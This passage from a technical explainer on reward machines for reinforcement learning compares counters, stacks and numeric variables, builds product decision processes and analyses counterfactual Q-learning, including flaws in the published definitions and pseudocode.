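Varricchione and colleagues replace the counters with a stack. Their pushdown reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, Σ, Γ, Z, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where U is the set of states, u₀ is the initial state, F is the set of terminal states and Σ is the set of labels. Γ is a finite set of stack symbols, and Z is the symbol on the stack at the start. The transition function δᵤ maps the current state, the label and the top stack symbol to the next state and a string of symbols that replaces the top one. The reward function δᵣ maps the same three inputs to a number.

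The machine also makes all available silent moves before the next environment step. It must be deterministic, so a state and top symbol that permit a silent move cannot also permit a move that reads a label.

The task with cupboards and drawers needs one working state. In the table, x stands for either kind of furniture, and x* marks the first item the robot opened:

| Top of the stack | Event | Change to the stack | Next state | Reward |
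|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | opens x | push x* | u₀ | 0 |
| anything else | opens x | push x | u₀ | 0 |
| x | closes x | pop | u₀ | 0 |
| x* | closes x | pop | end | 1 |
| Z, or the other kind | closes x | none | end | 0 |

Steps without an event change nothing. On the sequence ( [ ] ), the stack above Z goes from (* to (* [ and back to (*, and the last closing earns the reward. On ( [ ) ], the robot tries to close a cupboard while a drawer is on top of the stack, so the episode ends at the third event. The star prevents a late reward, just as storing one less than the true count does in a CRA.

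Pushdown reward machines can express the tasks in the deterministic context-free languages. A context-free language has a grammar whose rules each replace a single symbol by a string. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. With u, d, l and r for the four directions and t for the treasure, the rules for the path are

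P → u P d | d P u | l P r | r P l | t

Each of the first four rules adds a step on the way out and the opposite step on the way back. "Deterministic" means that the machine has at most one possible move at each point. The treasure marks where the agent turns round. Without such a marker, a machine reading a word followed by its reversal would have to be nondeterministic, because the middle could be at any of several points.

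A stack can also replace one counter, because the number of identical symbols on it can serve as the count. Varricchione and colleagues use this to translate any one-counter CRA that gives numbers as rewards. The translation carries out a subtraction through silent moves and attaches the reward to the last of them, but their product MDP takes the reward from the move that reads the label. An implementation that follows both definitions exactly would lose the reward. Adding up the rewards from all the moves in a step avoids this.

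They also write that CRAs with two or more counters are strictly more expressive than pushdown reward machines. This is true if the CRA can make silent moves. With one move per step, each kind of machine can handle a task that the other can't, since the furniture task needs a stack and A^N B^N C^N needs counters.

### How much of the stack the agent needs

An agent that observes the whole stack may have to learn how to act for a very large number of stacks. If the machine pushes one of four directions at each step, there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible stacks after 50 steps, though fewer can occur in a real maze because it has walls. Varricchione and colleagues therefore define two types of policy. A full policy chooses actions from the environment state, the machine state and the entire stack. A top-k policy uses only the top k symbols of the stack, along with the two states. With k = 1 and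 four directions, it distinguishes at most five stack cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack.

Observing the top symbol is enough in the maze, because it determines the next step on the way back, but some tasks require the agent to observe more of the stack. In an appendix, Varricchione and colleagues describe a task in which the stack holds one symbol for each of one to five paint stains, and the agent does best by asking for exactly as many units of soap as there are stains. They trained five agents, each observing a different number of top symbols, from one to five. The more symbols an agent observed, the better its policy, and only the agent that observed all five was optimal.

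They offer a test for whether a policy that sees only the top k stack symbols does worse than one that sees the full stack. The designer solves the product MDP with the full stack and groups the states that differ only below the top k symbols. If the states in each group have the same value and the same optimal actions, the best top-k policy is as good as the best full-stack policy. The test can fail even when a top-k policy is optimal. In the maze, a longer stack means a longer way home and so a lower discounted value, but the optimal action is the same. The designer must also solve the large problem that the top-k policy was supposed to avoid, with a cap on the stack's height to keep the problem finite.

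The case for a stack over counters rests mainly on these small policies. Varricchione and colleagues prove that for a word followed by a marker and the word's reversal, any CRA needs a number of counter combinations that grows exponentially with episode length. A top-k policy has a fixed size. But this compares an agent that observes all of its machine's memory with one that observes a small part, and a policy over the full stack also grows exponentially on this task. The top-k policy stays small because it hides most of the memory from the agent. A designer could also hide a counter's value and show the agent only whether it is zero, but a stack makes it much easier to find a small part worth showing.

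### What the experiments found

Varricchione and colleagues first compared the two machines in the letter grid, with a probability of ½ that A turns into B after each visit. They trained one agent on the top of the stack and one on the full stack, both with Q-learning. Two more used a CRA, one with plain Q-learning and one with counterfactual experience. The top-of-stack agent and the counterfactual CRA agent learned the task. The other two improved only towards the end of training and performed about equally. This fits the explanation that hiding memory helps. The best action in the letter grid depends on the stage of the task, not the exact count, so the top-of-stack agent loses nothing by ignoring the count.

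The maze was meant to show where a stack is preferable:

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stack | learned | learned | learned |
| Full stack | learned | failed | failed |
| CRA, plain Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| CRA, counterfactual experience | failed | failed | failed |

The CRA stored the path as a number in base 4. At step i it had to add as much as 3 × 4^i, but it can add only constants, so it added 4 repeatedly. The number of operations per step grew exponentially, and each episode had a real-time limit. Varricchione and colleagues think this limit probably ended many episodes early. The result therefore shows in practice how much time silent moves can take. It is weaker evidence about how well an agent learns from counters, because the agents may have run out of time while the machine was still adding.

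In a harder version of the maze with several treasures, the top-of-stack agent learned on both the 10 × 10 and the 20 × 20 grid, and the full-stack agent learned on neither. This experiment did not include a CRA agent.

The last comparison used a continuous environment in which the agent touches eight numbered balls. It must then go through those numbers in reverse order, touching one of two further balls for each odd number and the other for each even number. An agent given the top of the stack learned this on both maps. A neural network without memory and one with a recurrent memory did worse on the smaller map and failed on the larger one. Neither had access to the machine, so the experiment shows that a ready-made memory helps. Because there were only eight symbols to store, a finite reward machine could also have supplied that memory.

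Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between counters and a stack case by case. They prefer the stack when a top-k policy is good enough and the policy must be small.

### If every episode ends, every count is finite

Reinforcement learning usually caps the length of an episode, which removes most of these distinctions. Bester proves that the designer can then unfold any CRA into a finite reward machine. The same argument works for a stack, because it can only reach a limited height in a fixed number of steps. A finite machine can therefore solve any capped counting problem that the larger machines can.

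This objection is correct. Bester and colleagues say they prove that an agent with a CRA can solve a larger set of tasks, but they also restrict their attention to episodes with a maximum length, and under that restriction the set is no larger. What the designer gains is one short machine that works for every N. How much this is worth depends on the task. If no count, value or stack height exceeds 20, the smallest finite machines have the following sizes:

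| Task | States, with one terminal state |
|---|---|
| "Repeat y times" | 22 |
| A^N B^N | 41 |
| A^N B^N C^N | 232 |
| Matched brackets of two kinds | 2,097,152 |

A short program can generate 41 states, or even 232, so counters save the designer only a modest amount of work at this scale. With two kinds of brackets, however, each extra level of nesting doubles the size of the finite machine, and at 40 levels it has more than two trillion states. Listing them all is impractical, just as it would be impractical to write software by listing every possible state of a computer's memory, which is also finite.

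The short machine can also help an agent with tasks longer than those it trained on. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents to make four deliveries in a given order and tested them on eight. Hierarchical learners eventually completed the longer task consistently when they chose each delivery from the whole stack and carried it out using only the top symbols. A finite machine built for four deliveries would have no states for the other four.

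The objection does not apply to registers. If door codes can be any whole number, the machine has infinitely many codes to distinguish after a single step. Only a limit on the codes themselves makes the task finite.

The 2025 numeric machines of Levina and colleagues express only regular tasks even without a cap on the episode, because their variables are bounded.

The machines compare as follows:

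| Machine | Memory | What it can test | Tasks it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite reward machine | Finitely many states | The label | Regular tasks, such as at most 3 visits |
| Numeric reward machine (2025) | Finitely many states, with bounded variables in the environment | The label, and whether a variable fell or reached its goal | Regular tasks, often in a shorter form |
| CRA with one counter, one move per step | States and one counter | The label, and whether the counter is zero | A^N B^N, brackets of one kind |
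| CRA with several counters, one move per step | States and a fixed number of counters | The label, and which counters are zero | A^N B^N C^N, but not brackets of two kinds |
| CRA with at least two counters and silent moves | The same | The same | Any decidable task, sometimes with exponentially many moves |
| Pushdown reward machine | States and a stack | The label and the top symbol | Brackets of two kinds, retracing a path, but not A^N B^N C^N |
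| Register automaton without arithmetic | States and stored values | The event, and whether two values are equal | Finding the door with a given code, but not A^N B^N |
| RML monitor | The remaining term and its stored values | Event patterns and numeric conditions | A^N B^N, "repeat y times" |

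## Combining the machine with the environment's decision process

The agent needs a decision process in which the reward is Markovian. For an ordinary reward machine, the designer gets one by pairing the environment state with the machine state. If the machine has counters, the combined state must also include their values.

### Building the product for a CRA

Bester and colleagues define the product for a CRA with k counters and call it an automaton-augmented MDP. A designer can build it in four steps:

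1. **States.** Each state is a triple ⟨s, u, c⟩ of an environment state, a machine state and the counter values. An episode starts in u₀ with every counter at 0.
2. **Transitions.** Suppose u is a working state and action a takes the environment from s to s′. The label is σ = L(s, a, s′), and δ(u, σ, Z(c)) gives the next machine state u′ and the changes m. The product moves to ⟨s′, u′, c + m⟩ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Every other triple that contains s′ has probability 0.
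3. **Reward.** The reward is λ(u, σ, Z(c)) applied to (s, a, s′).
4. **Terminal states.** If u is terminal, the environment may keep moving, but u and c stay as they are.

The output function λ covers only working states, so the definition does not specify the reward after the task ends. This reward should be 0, but a learning program that ends the episode at a terminal state never uses it.

In the office task, for example, an agent that has collected three items of mail and made one coffee is in ⟨u₁, (1, 1)⟩. Suppose it steps towards the coffee machine from an adjacent cell, on a slippery floor where the step succeeds with probability 0.9. The product then moves to ⟨coffee cell, u₁, (0, 2)⟩ with probability 0.9 and stays in ⟨same cell, u₁, (1, 1)⟩ with probability 0.1, with all the randomness coming from the environment.

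### Why the agent needs the whole count

If the agent were given only the zero test for each counter, its state would not be Markovian, even though the machine's rules depend only on that test. In the letter task, counter values of 1 and 7 give the same zero-test result, but after one more C they become 0 and 6, which give different results.

The lost information can change the best action. Take the version of the letter machine that rewards the last C on time, and put the agent next to the C cell in state u₁ with the counter at c. It needs c + 1 visits, and each visit after the first takes two steps, one out of the cell and one back in. The reward therefore comes on step 2c + 1 and is worth γ²ᶜ. Now add an exit beside the agent that ends the episode immediately with a reward of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

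| Counter | Finish the task | Take the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

The agent should finish when the count is 1 or 3 and leave when it is 7. Without the exit, it should head for the C cell whatever the count.

### The environment must be Markovian too

The transition rule takes p(s′ | s, a) from the environment, which is valid only if the agent's current observation and action are enough to predict its next observation. They are not enough in the letter grid, because N is hidden. When N is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, an agent that returns after one visit to A finds a B with probability 1/3. After two visits to A the probability is 1/2, and after three it is 1.

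The product still works here, partly by luck. In u₀ the counter holds the missing information, which is the number of visits to A, and once the machine is in u₁ the cell always shows B. The triples are Markovian, but their transition probabilities depend on c, which the published formula does not allow for. Similarly, whether the mail room is empty depends on how many items the agent has already taken, which the first counter records.

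Counters can make up for a hidden part of the environment only if they happen to count it, and they do not when an agent collects boxes from different places.

### How far a counter can rise

Bester and colleagues limit each episode to H steps, which also limits the counters. If the largest increment in the table is m, a counter that starts at 0 is at most m after one step, 2m after two, and so on. The bound is

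Γ = H × m

For the letter machine with H = 100, Γ is 100, but the counter can reach only about 50 because the agent has to leave the A cell before it can enter it again. The bound can be much looser for other machines. The CRA that checks whether the agent has seen A at least M times adds M − 1 to its counter on the first A and then only counts down. With M = 50, the formula gives 4,900, but the counter never exceeds 49.

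The formula gives too low a bound for the PuckWorld machine. The machine's counters start at N and only fall, so the largest increment is 0 and Γ = 0. A designer who allows nonzero starting values should add them to the bound.

The published definition also mistakenly limits counters to the values 1 to Γ, although the algorithms in the same paper start them at 0. A table built from this definition has no entry for the start of an episode. The algorithm for counterfactual experience uses the same range to choose which entries to update. The published letter machine gives its reward only when the counter is at 0, so a program that followed the algorithm literally would never learn about the reward. The experiments succeeded, so the code presumably included 0.

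Bester's thesis keeps the range starting at 1 in its definition but starts it at 0 when calculating the size of the unfolded machine. It also has a misprint of its own, in which the function that updates the counters gives the next machine state.

### The size of the product

Suppose a grid has 100 cells, the machine has three working states and two counters, and H is 100 with increments of at most 1. Leaving out terminal states, the product has

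100 × 3 × 101² = 3,060,300 states.

If the task never counts past 10, the number falls to 100 × 3 × 11² = 36,300. With four actions, the Q-table has about 12.2 million entries in the larger case and 145,200 in the smaller one. At 8 bytes per entry, even the larger table takes only about 98 megabytes. The main difficulty is that the agent has to try the actions many times in every state that matters.

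A bound from the task is therefore much more useful than one from the horizon. Even 36,300 is too high for the office task, which also has three working states and two counters. With at most 10 items of mail, only 76 of the 363 working configurations can occur, so the agent can reach at most 7,600 product states on such a grid. A program can avoid storing the unreachable states by adding each state to the table only when the agent first reaches it.

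The construction also leaves the number of remaining steps out of the state. If the episode stops after 100 steps, an agent that needs five more steps can finish from step 10 but not from step 98, although ⟨s, u, c⟩ may be the same at both times. If the program treats the time limit as the end of the task, the value of ⟨s, u, c⟩ therefore depends on how many steps are left. Adding that number to the state fixes this, but it multiplies the 3,060,300 states by 100.

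Treating the time limit as an interruption takes less computation. On the last step, the program uses the normal Q-learning target, including the value of the next state, instead of the reward alone. The agent then learns the values for a task without a deadline, which is usually what the designer wants.

### Counters do not shrink the learning problem

In the example above, the thesis's unfolded reward machine has 3 × 101² = 30,603 working states. Pairing them with 100 cells gives 3,060,300 product states again. Each state in one product corresponds to exactly one state in the other, with the same transitions and rewards.

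Bester proves that counterfactual experience gives the agent the same information with either machine, and concludes that the two need the same amount of experience. The two learning curves in the thesis's letter grid experiment are nearly identical, which is consistent with this conclusion. Counters reduce the description from 30,603 working states to three, but an agent with a Q-table still has just as much to learn.

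### Why a numeric machine needs unfolding

Pairing the agent's cell with the two working states of the 2025 box machine by Levina and colleagues gives a very small product, but its reward is not Markovian.

Suppose a corridor has five cells, with the station in the middle and a box at each end. The agent is at the station in u₀ (no box) and steps right. If γ is 0.9 and the agent takes the shortest route from then on, the value of this step depends on which boxes are left:

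| Boxes left | Steps to finish | Return after stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 0.48 |
| Only the right one | 4 | 0.73 |
| Only the left one | 6 | 0.59 |

The Q-table has a single entry for all three cases. A fixed policy does no better, because it always sends the agent out of the station in the same direction when the agent is looking for a box. The agent collects one box, delivers it, and then goes back to the same end of the corridor.

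Including the number of remaining boxes separates the first row from the others, but not the second row from the third. In this corridor, a policy that uses the count can still be optimal. It goes right when two boxes remain and left when one remains. Because it always takes the right box first, the last box is always the left one. The same approach works in any deterministic grid with a fixed starting point and fixed boxes, and all the maps in the 2025 delivery experiments are of this kind.

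However, Q-learning is not guaranteed to find such a policy. While exploring, the agent sometimes takes the left box first, so both cases with one box remaining update the same entry. If the agent can slip and pick up the wrong box, the count may not be enough for an optimal policy.

Levina and colleagues' translation into a Boolean machine follows the numeric machine's transitions and creates new states as the variable w falls through its possible values. Each box gets its own proposition, because the signal "w has decreased" does not identify the box. For two boxes, the result looks like this:

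| State | Situation | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | both boxes left | picks up 1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | both boxes left | picks up 2 | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | carrying 1, 2 left | arrives at the station | u₃ | 0 |
| u₂ | carrying 2, 1 left | arrives at the station | u₄ | 0 |
| u₃ | 2 left | picks up 2 | u₅ | 0 |
| u₄ | 1 left | picks up 1 | u₆ | 0 |
| u₅ | carrying 2, none left | arrives at the station | end | 1 |
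| u₆ | carrying 1, none left | arrives at the station | end | 1 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. In the corridor, the three cases at the station now correspond to u₀, u₃ and u₄, so each has its own Q-values.

### Counts, subsets and orders

The states u₅ and u₆ differ only in the order in which the agent collected the boxes. In both, it has to carry the last box to the station, so a designer can merge them. With two boxes, this saves one state. With eight, it matters far more:

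| What the machine remembers | Possibilities for eight boxes | Working states, including whether the agent carries a box |
|---|---|---|
| How many boxes are left | 9 | 16 |
| Which boxes are left | 2⁸ = 256 | 510 |
| Which boxes the agent has taken, in order | 109,601 | 178,881 |

The last row counts the ordered sequences of zero to eight different boxes, for a total of 1 + 8 + 8 × 7 + 8 × 7 × 6 + … + 8!.

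The published translation appears to produce the largest of these machines. Levina and colleagues say its states cover each possible completion order, and their drawing for two boxes shows u₅ and u₆ as separate states. They also say the translated machine can contain "symmetric states", which have the same Q-values. They merge these only in a later design, the agenda reward machine, which labels each state with its depth, the set of remaining subtasks and the current objective. Merging states with the same label gives the 510 working states in the table.

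The Boolean machine grows faster than the exponential rate Levina and colleagues describe. Remembering the set of boxes takes exponentially many states, but remembering their order takes more than N! states, a number that grows faster than any exponential.

In the experiments, runs with the Boolean machine and more than five boxes ran out of memory on computers with a 16 GiB limit. For six boxes, a machine that remembers the order has 3,193 working states, while one that remembers only the set has 126. On the 10 by 10 grid with four actions, a plain Q-table would need about 1.3 million entries for the first machine and 50,400 for the second. Neither table comes close to 16 GiB, so the implementation must have used a lot of memory for something else. The failure is still evidence against the unmerged translation, but not against Boolean reward machines in general, because the merged machine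 is also an ordinary Boolean reward machine.

The rewards in this task depend only on how many boxes are left and whether the agent is carrying one, so a machine with 16 working states is enough to compute them. The larger machines are there to help the agent choose where to go, which requires knowing the set of remaining boxes but not the order.

If the environment state already shows which boxes remain, the count is enough. The designer can even use the two-state numeric machine without unfolding it, because the environment state determines w and all its signals. The 256 possibilities are now part of the environment state, so each cell has up to 256 versions. But a neural network can receive them as eight yes-or-no inputs, which is much more convenient than hundreds of separate machine states.

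The count is also enough if all the items come from one place, such as the mail room, because where the agent has to go next doesn't depend on which item it took first.

### Episodes without a limit

Bester and colleagues write that CRAs are not restricted to episodes of limited length, but they analyse only such episodes. Without a limit on episode length, a counter can take any value 0, 1, 2, …, so the product has countably many states.

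Much of the theory still holds. A CRA's table has finitely many rows, and each row gives a reward function over a finite environment, so the rewards are bounded. With γ below 1, every return is therefore finite. By the standard argument, the equations for the optimal Q-values have exactly one bounded solution, and acting greedily on it is optimal.

The convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not carry over as easily. Bester and colleagues rely on the 1992 proof by Watkins and Dayan, which assumes finitely many states. With infinitely many states, the agent has updated only finitely many table entries at any moment, so the whole table is never close to correct. An agent that keeps visiting A in one endless episode may also pass through ⟨u₀, 1⟩, ⟨u₀, 2⟩, ⟨u₀, 3⟩, ... without ever returning to any of them, which violates the requirement to try every action in every state infinitely often.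 Regular restarts can help the agent revisit states, but convergence with an infinite table still needs a separate proof.

With discounting, a designer can cap the counters and bound the effect on the optimal value. Suppose the only reward is a 1 for completing the task, and counters start at 0 and rise by at most 1 per step. The designer ends the episode with no reward as soon as a counter exceeds a cap C. A counter needs at least C + 1 steps to exceed the cap, and the capped task is identical to the uncapped one until then. The cap therefore changes the optimal value at the start by at most γ^C, where γ is the discount factor.

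A cap of 44 keeps the error below 0.01 when γ = 0.9, but γ = 0.99 requires a cap of 459. The product is finite, so the usual guarantee for Q-learning applies. The bound holds only from the start of the episode, so an agent whose counter is already near the cap may act badly.

### Giving the counters to a neural network

A neural network needs the triple ⟨s, u, c⟩ as a list of numbers. The thesis encodes the machine state as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the current state and 0 everywhere else. It then appends this vector and the raw counter values to the environment state. In the office task, an agent at position (4, 7) in configuration ⟨u₁, (1, 1)⟩ would have the input

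(4, 7, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1).

The unfolded machine with a limit of 10 on both counters has 363 working states, so the same one-hot method gives 365 inputs. Counters may help here with learning as well as with writing the machine. When a count is a single number, what the network learns at 6 and 8 may carry over to 7, whereas the one-hot encoding represents 6, 7 and 8 as unrelated inputs. The equal-efficiency result for the two machines does not rule this out, because it concerns the information in the training examples, not how a network generalises from them.

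Raw counts can also make training unstable, because a count of 100 is much larger than the other inputs, which are 0 or 1. Designers often rescale large inputs for this reason, but dividing by Γ = 100 shrinks the difference between counts of 0 and 1 to 0.01, and the machine's rules depend only on that difference. Including the zero-test vector alongside the scaled counts adds no information, but the network then does not have to learn a sharp change at zero. With any of these encodings, results remain unreliable for counts far above those in training.

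### Checking the product

A faulty product often produces no error message, only an agent that learns slowly or settles on a strange policy. The following checks are cheap on a small version of the task:

| Check | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| For each state and action, the probabilities in the transition table add up to 1 | Two edges that apply at once, or a missing edge |
| Repeated steps with the same ⟨s, u, c⟩, a and s′ give the same reward and next configuration | A state that contains only the zero test, or boxes that the agent cannot observe |
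| How often each next state follows does not depend on earlier events | An environment that hides something the counters do not record |
| The machine, run by itself on the recorded labels, gives the same rewards as the product | Counters that keep their values between episodes, or a reward that the program looks up too late |
| Every counter stays between 0 and Γ | A bound that is too low, or a subtraction at zero |
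| The target is the reward alone when the task ends, but not when time runs out | A time limit that the program treats as the end of the task |

A program can easily look up the reward too late, after it has updated the counters. In the office task with two items of mail, the agent makes its first delivery in ⟨u₂, (0, 1)⟩, which lowers the second counter to 0. If the program looks up the reward after this update, it uses the row for the last delivery and gives a reward of 1 too early.

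It also helps to compare the learned Q-values with exact ones on a task small enough to solve by hand. In the corridor with two boxes, stepping right from the station at the start should be worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. After the agent has delivered the left box, the same step should be worth about 0.73. If the program gives the same number in both cases, its state doesn't record which boxes are left.

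## Learning from counterfactual experience

An agent with a Q-table must learn separate values for every pair of environment state and configuration. Plain Q-learning updates one table entry per environment step, which is slow when there are thousands of configurations. But in many tasks, the counters don't affect how the agent moves between cells, and the designer's table gives the reward for every configuration. The program can therefore compute what the same step would have earned in the other configurations and learn from these additional training examples, which are called counterfactual experience.

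### Counterfactual experience in a finite machine

In the corridor with the office on the left and the coffee machine on the right, an agent without coffee steps left from the middle cell into the office, so the label is {o}. The reward machine is in u₀ (no coffee yet), stays there and gives a reward of 0. According to the same table, the task would have ended with a reward of 1 if the reward machine had been in u₁ (has coffee). The program updates from both outcomes, so the agent learns the value of arriving with coffee before it has picked any up.

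This works only with an off-policy learner, such as Q-learning, which can learn about the best policy from actions that a different policy chose. In the corridor, the agent chose to go left using its values for u₀, but the result is just as informative about going left in u₁.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 along with the reward machine. Their algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps one Q-table per machine state and updates all of them after every step. It also accepts a list of machines for different tasks, so an agent on patrol that walks into the office also improves its tables for delivering coffee. In 2020, they generalized this to any off-policy learner and called the method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM).

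The 2018 experiments included four tasks in the office grid, with 30 trials. QRM quickly learned to solve each task optimally, while plain Q-learning had not found an optimal policy when training stopped. QRM also did better on ten tasks in a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. However, QRM reused each step of experience across tasks as well as across machine states, while plain Q-learning trained on each task separately, so the experiments don't show how much each kind of reuse contributed.

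### Counterfactual Q-learning

Bester and colleagues extend the method to CRAs by looping over counter values as well as machine states. Their algorithm, counterfactual Q-learning (CQL), works like this:

1. Set every entry q(s, u, c, a) to 0.
2. At the start of an episode, put the machine in u₀ with all counters at 0 and observe the environment state s.
3. Choose an action a using the entries for the real configuration ⟨u, c⟩. This is usually the best action and sometimes a random one.
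4. Carry out a, observe s′ and compute the label σ = L(s, a, s′).
5. For every working state uᵢ and every vector of counter values cⱼ, look up the machine's response to σ and Z(cⱼ). This gives a reward r and a next configuration ⟨uₖ, cₖ⟩.
6. Shift q(s, uᵢ, cⱼ, a) towards r if uₖ or s′ is terminal, and towards r + γ max q(s′, uₖ, cₖ, a′) otherwise.
7. Move the real machine to its next configuration, make s′ the current state, and return to step 3 unless the episode is over.

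Only steps 5 and 6 differ from plain Q-learning on the product MDP. The loop includes the real configuration, which therefore needs no separate update.

The published pseudocode needs two repairs besides starting the counters at 0 instead of 1. It never sets the current state to s′, so a literal copy would choose every action as if the agent were still in its starting state. Bester's thesis adds the missing line. The loop also fails at the upper bound Γ when a rule adds 1, because the table has no entry for Γ + 1. The program can skip that update, since no real counter exceeds Γ within an episode.

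### One step that updates several configurations

In the letter task, the agent counts A's in u₀ and counts C's back down in u₁. Take the version of the machine that rewards the last C on time. Suppose the agent has seen one A, so its real configuration is ⟨u₀, 1⟩, and it wanders into the C cell too early. It then steps out and back in twice more. With γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 1 and a table that starts at 0, the entries for stepping into the C cell develop as follows:

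| Configuration in the loop | Next configuration | Reward | Entry after 1st visit | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨u₀, 0⟩, ⟨u₀, 1⟩ and ⟨u₀, 2⟩ | unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⟨u₁, 0⟩ | end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ⟨u₁, 1⟩ | ⟨u₁, 0⟩ | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| ⟨u₁, 2⟩ | ⟨u₁, 1⟩ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

Each visit makes six updates if the counter runs from 0 to 2. On the first visit, only ⟨u₁, 0⟩ leads to a reward. When the agent steps out, it learns that leaving the cell in ⟨u₁, 0⟩ is worth 0.9, because it can come straight back. The second visit passes this value on to ⟨u₁, 1⟩, and the third to ⟨u₁, 2⟩. These values are correct, though the agent has never been in u₁. Plain Q-learning would have updated only the entry for ⟨u₀, 1⟩, which stays at 0.

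Learning from counterfactual experience helps most when rewards are rare. A plain learner gets no useful signal until it completes the whole task by accident, which becomes less likely as the task gets longer. Bester's thesis compared a plain DQN in the letter grid with one that used CRM on a finite machine. As the sequence grew longer, the number of samples needed rose much faster for the plain DQN. Rewards became rare in its replay memory, the store of past steps from which a DQN trains, but stayed about equally common in the CRM agent's memory.

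### The cost of each step

The loop makes |U| · (Γ + 1)ᵏ updates per environment step, where k is the number of counters. For three working states and two counters, this gives:

| Highest counter value | Updates per step | Updates in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 363 | 36.3 million |
| 100 | 30,603 | 3.06 billion |

Learning curves usually plot success against environment steps, so they don't show this extra computation. Steps on a real robot are slow compared with arithmetic, so 30,603 updates may be worthwhile. In a fast simulator, running plain Q-learning for more steps may be quicker.

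A program can make the loop faster without changing its result. The machine's response depends only on its state and which counters are zero, so a machine with three states and two counters requires 3 × 2² = 12 table lookups per step. The program can then update all the entries that share a lookup as one block. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran their updates in parallel and suggested updating a random subset when there are too many.

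Bester and colleagues suggest keeping a cache of the counter values the agent has already seen and looping only over those. In the office task with at most three items of mail, the two counters of the machine given earlier can only take seven pairs of values: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2). With three working states, the loop makes at most 21 updates. Without a cache, and with the episode length limiting each counter to 100, it makes 30,603.

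With the cache, the agent no longer learns about counter values before it reaches them. In the example with the C cell, the agent has seen only the counter values 0 and 1, so the program would skip ⟨u₁, 2⟩. When the agent later counts two A's for the first time, all its entries for that count are still 0. The program has not kept the earlier steps that could have filled them in, so the agent has to walk through the relevant cells again. The loss is small if large counts are rare, but larger if each episode brings a higher count than the last.

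As long as the agent keeps exploring, the cache does not change the policy the agent eventually learns for reachable configurations, because each one enters the cache when the agent first encounters it.

### The convergence proof and its hidden condition

Bester and colleagues state that CQL converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning. In a one-sentence proof, they argue that counterfactual experiences follow the transition probabilities of the product MDP, which come from p(s′ | s, a), so the 1992 proof by Watkins and Dayan applies.

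The argument is sound for the model as defined. The loop uses the same s′ for every configuration, which correlates the errors in those entries but does not bias any of them. Exploration also becomes easier, because CQL without a cache only has to try every action repeatedly in every environment state, whereas plain Q-learning has to do so in every configuration.

The hidden condition is that p(s′ | s, a) does not mention the configuration. A step the agent took in one configuration is a fair sample for another only if the same outcomes would have been equally likely there. In symbols, this requires

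P(s′, σ | s, a, u, c) = P(s′, σ | s, a)

for every configuration ⟨u, c⟩ that can occur with s. Once the environment state and action are known, the configuration must give no further information about the next state or the label.

The formal definition guarantees this, because it makes the environment an MDP by itself and lets the label depend only on s, a and s′. The condition fails when the state the agent observes omits information that the machine tracks. Plain Q-learning on the product can still work in that case, because the configuration supplies the missing information, but CQL mixes outcomes that belong to different configurations. CQL is therefore less robust than plain Q-learning, a difference that the phrase "under the same conditions" obscures.

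### Boxes that disappear

Levina and colleagues describe such a failure in their delivery task, where each box disappears from the grid when the agent collects it. In an example with two boxes, if the agent has collected box 1 and returns to the cell where it was, nothing happens and the label is empty. The loop also applies this empty label to machine states in which box 1 has not been collected. The resulting experience is false, because in those states the agent would have picked up the box.

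In the corridor of five cells, with the station in the middle and a box at each end, the size of the error is easy to work out. Let box 1 be at the left end. When it is the only box left, an agent next to it needs three steps to finish: one to pick up the box and two to reach the station. With γ = 0.9, stepping left is therefore worth 0.81. If a share f of the updates for this entry are false, its value settles at

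0.81(1 − f) / (1 − 0.81f)

| Share of false updates | Learned value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| Half | 0.68 |
| Nine in ten | 0.30 |

Stepping left is still the best action here, so a low value does no harm by itself. It can do harm when both boxes remain and the agent has to choose which to collect first. If the agent has walked over one empty cell more often than the other, the two values are wrong by different amounts, and it may collect the boxes in the wrong order.

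Levina and colleagues avoid the problem by generating experience only for machine states that the agent can still reach. After the agent has collected box 1, it can no longer reach any state in which box 1 is waiting. But this means the agent gets less counterfactual experience as the episode goes on. With eight boxes, the merged machine has 510 working states, all reachable at the start. After four deliveries, 30 are still reachable, and when the last box is waiting, two are.

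The rule also discards many true experiences, since a step between two empty cells has the same result whichever boxes are left, and it lets some false ones through. For example, if the agent enters the cell with box 1 while carrying box 2, it collects nothing, because it can carry only one box, and the label is empty. The state in which it has delivered box 2 and is looking for box 1 is still reachable, so the program updates that state as if the cell had nothing to collect. A label meaning "box 1 is here" instead of "the agent has collected box 1" would prevent this, because the machine could ignore it while the agent is carrying something.

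The experiments compared two kinds of machine in two environments, Delivery and Office. Delivery used seven 10-by-10 grids with two to eight boxes. In Office, the agent had to bring coffee to between two and six offices in any order, and the offices stayed on the map after each visit.

| Environment | What happens to a completed target | CRM with the agenda machine, compared with the Boolean one |
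|---|---|---|
| Delivery | It disappears | Learned faster |
| Office | It stays | Learned at a similar rate |

Levina and colleagues explain that the agenda machine's labels list the remaining subtasks, which lets the program recognise more states as reachable and so keep more experience. In Office, every state remains available for counterfactual updates, so the labels make no difference. The agenda machine is smaller in Office too, so the result there also counts against the simpler explanation that it learns faster just because of its size.

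CRM still learned the delivery task with the agenda machine, even when there were eight boxes. None of the reported runs kept the false experiences, so the results show how much discarding experience hurts learning, but not how much keeping false experience would.

### Does the letter grid meet the condition?

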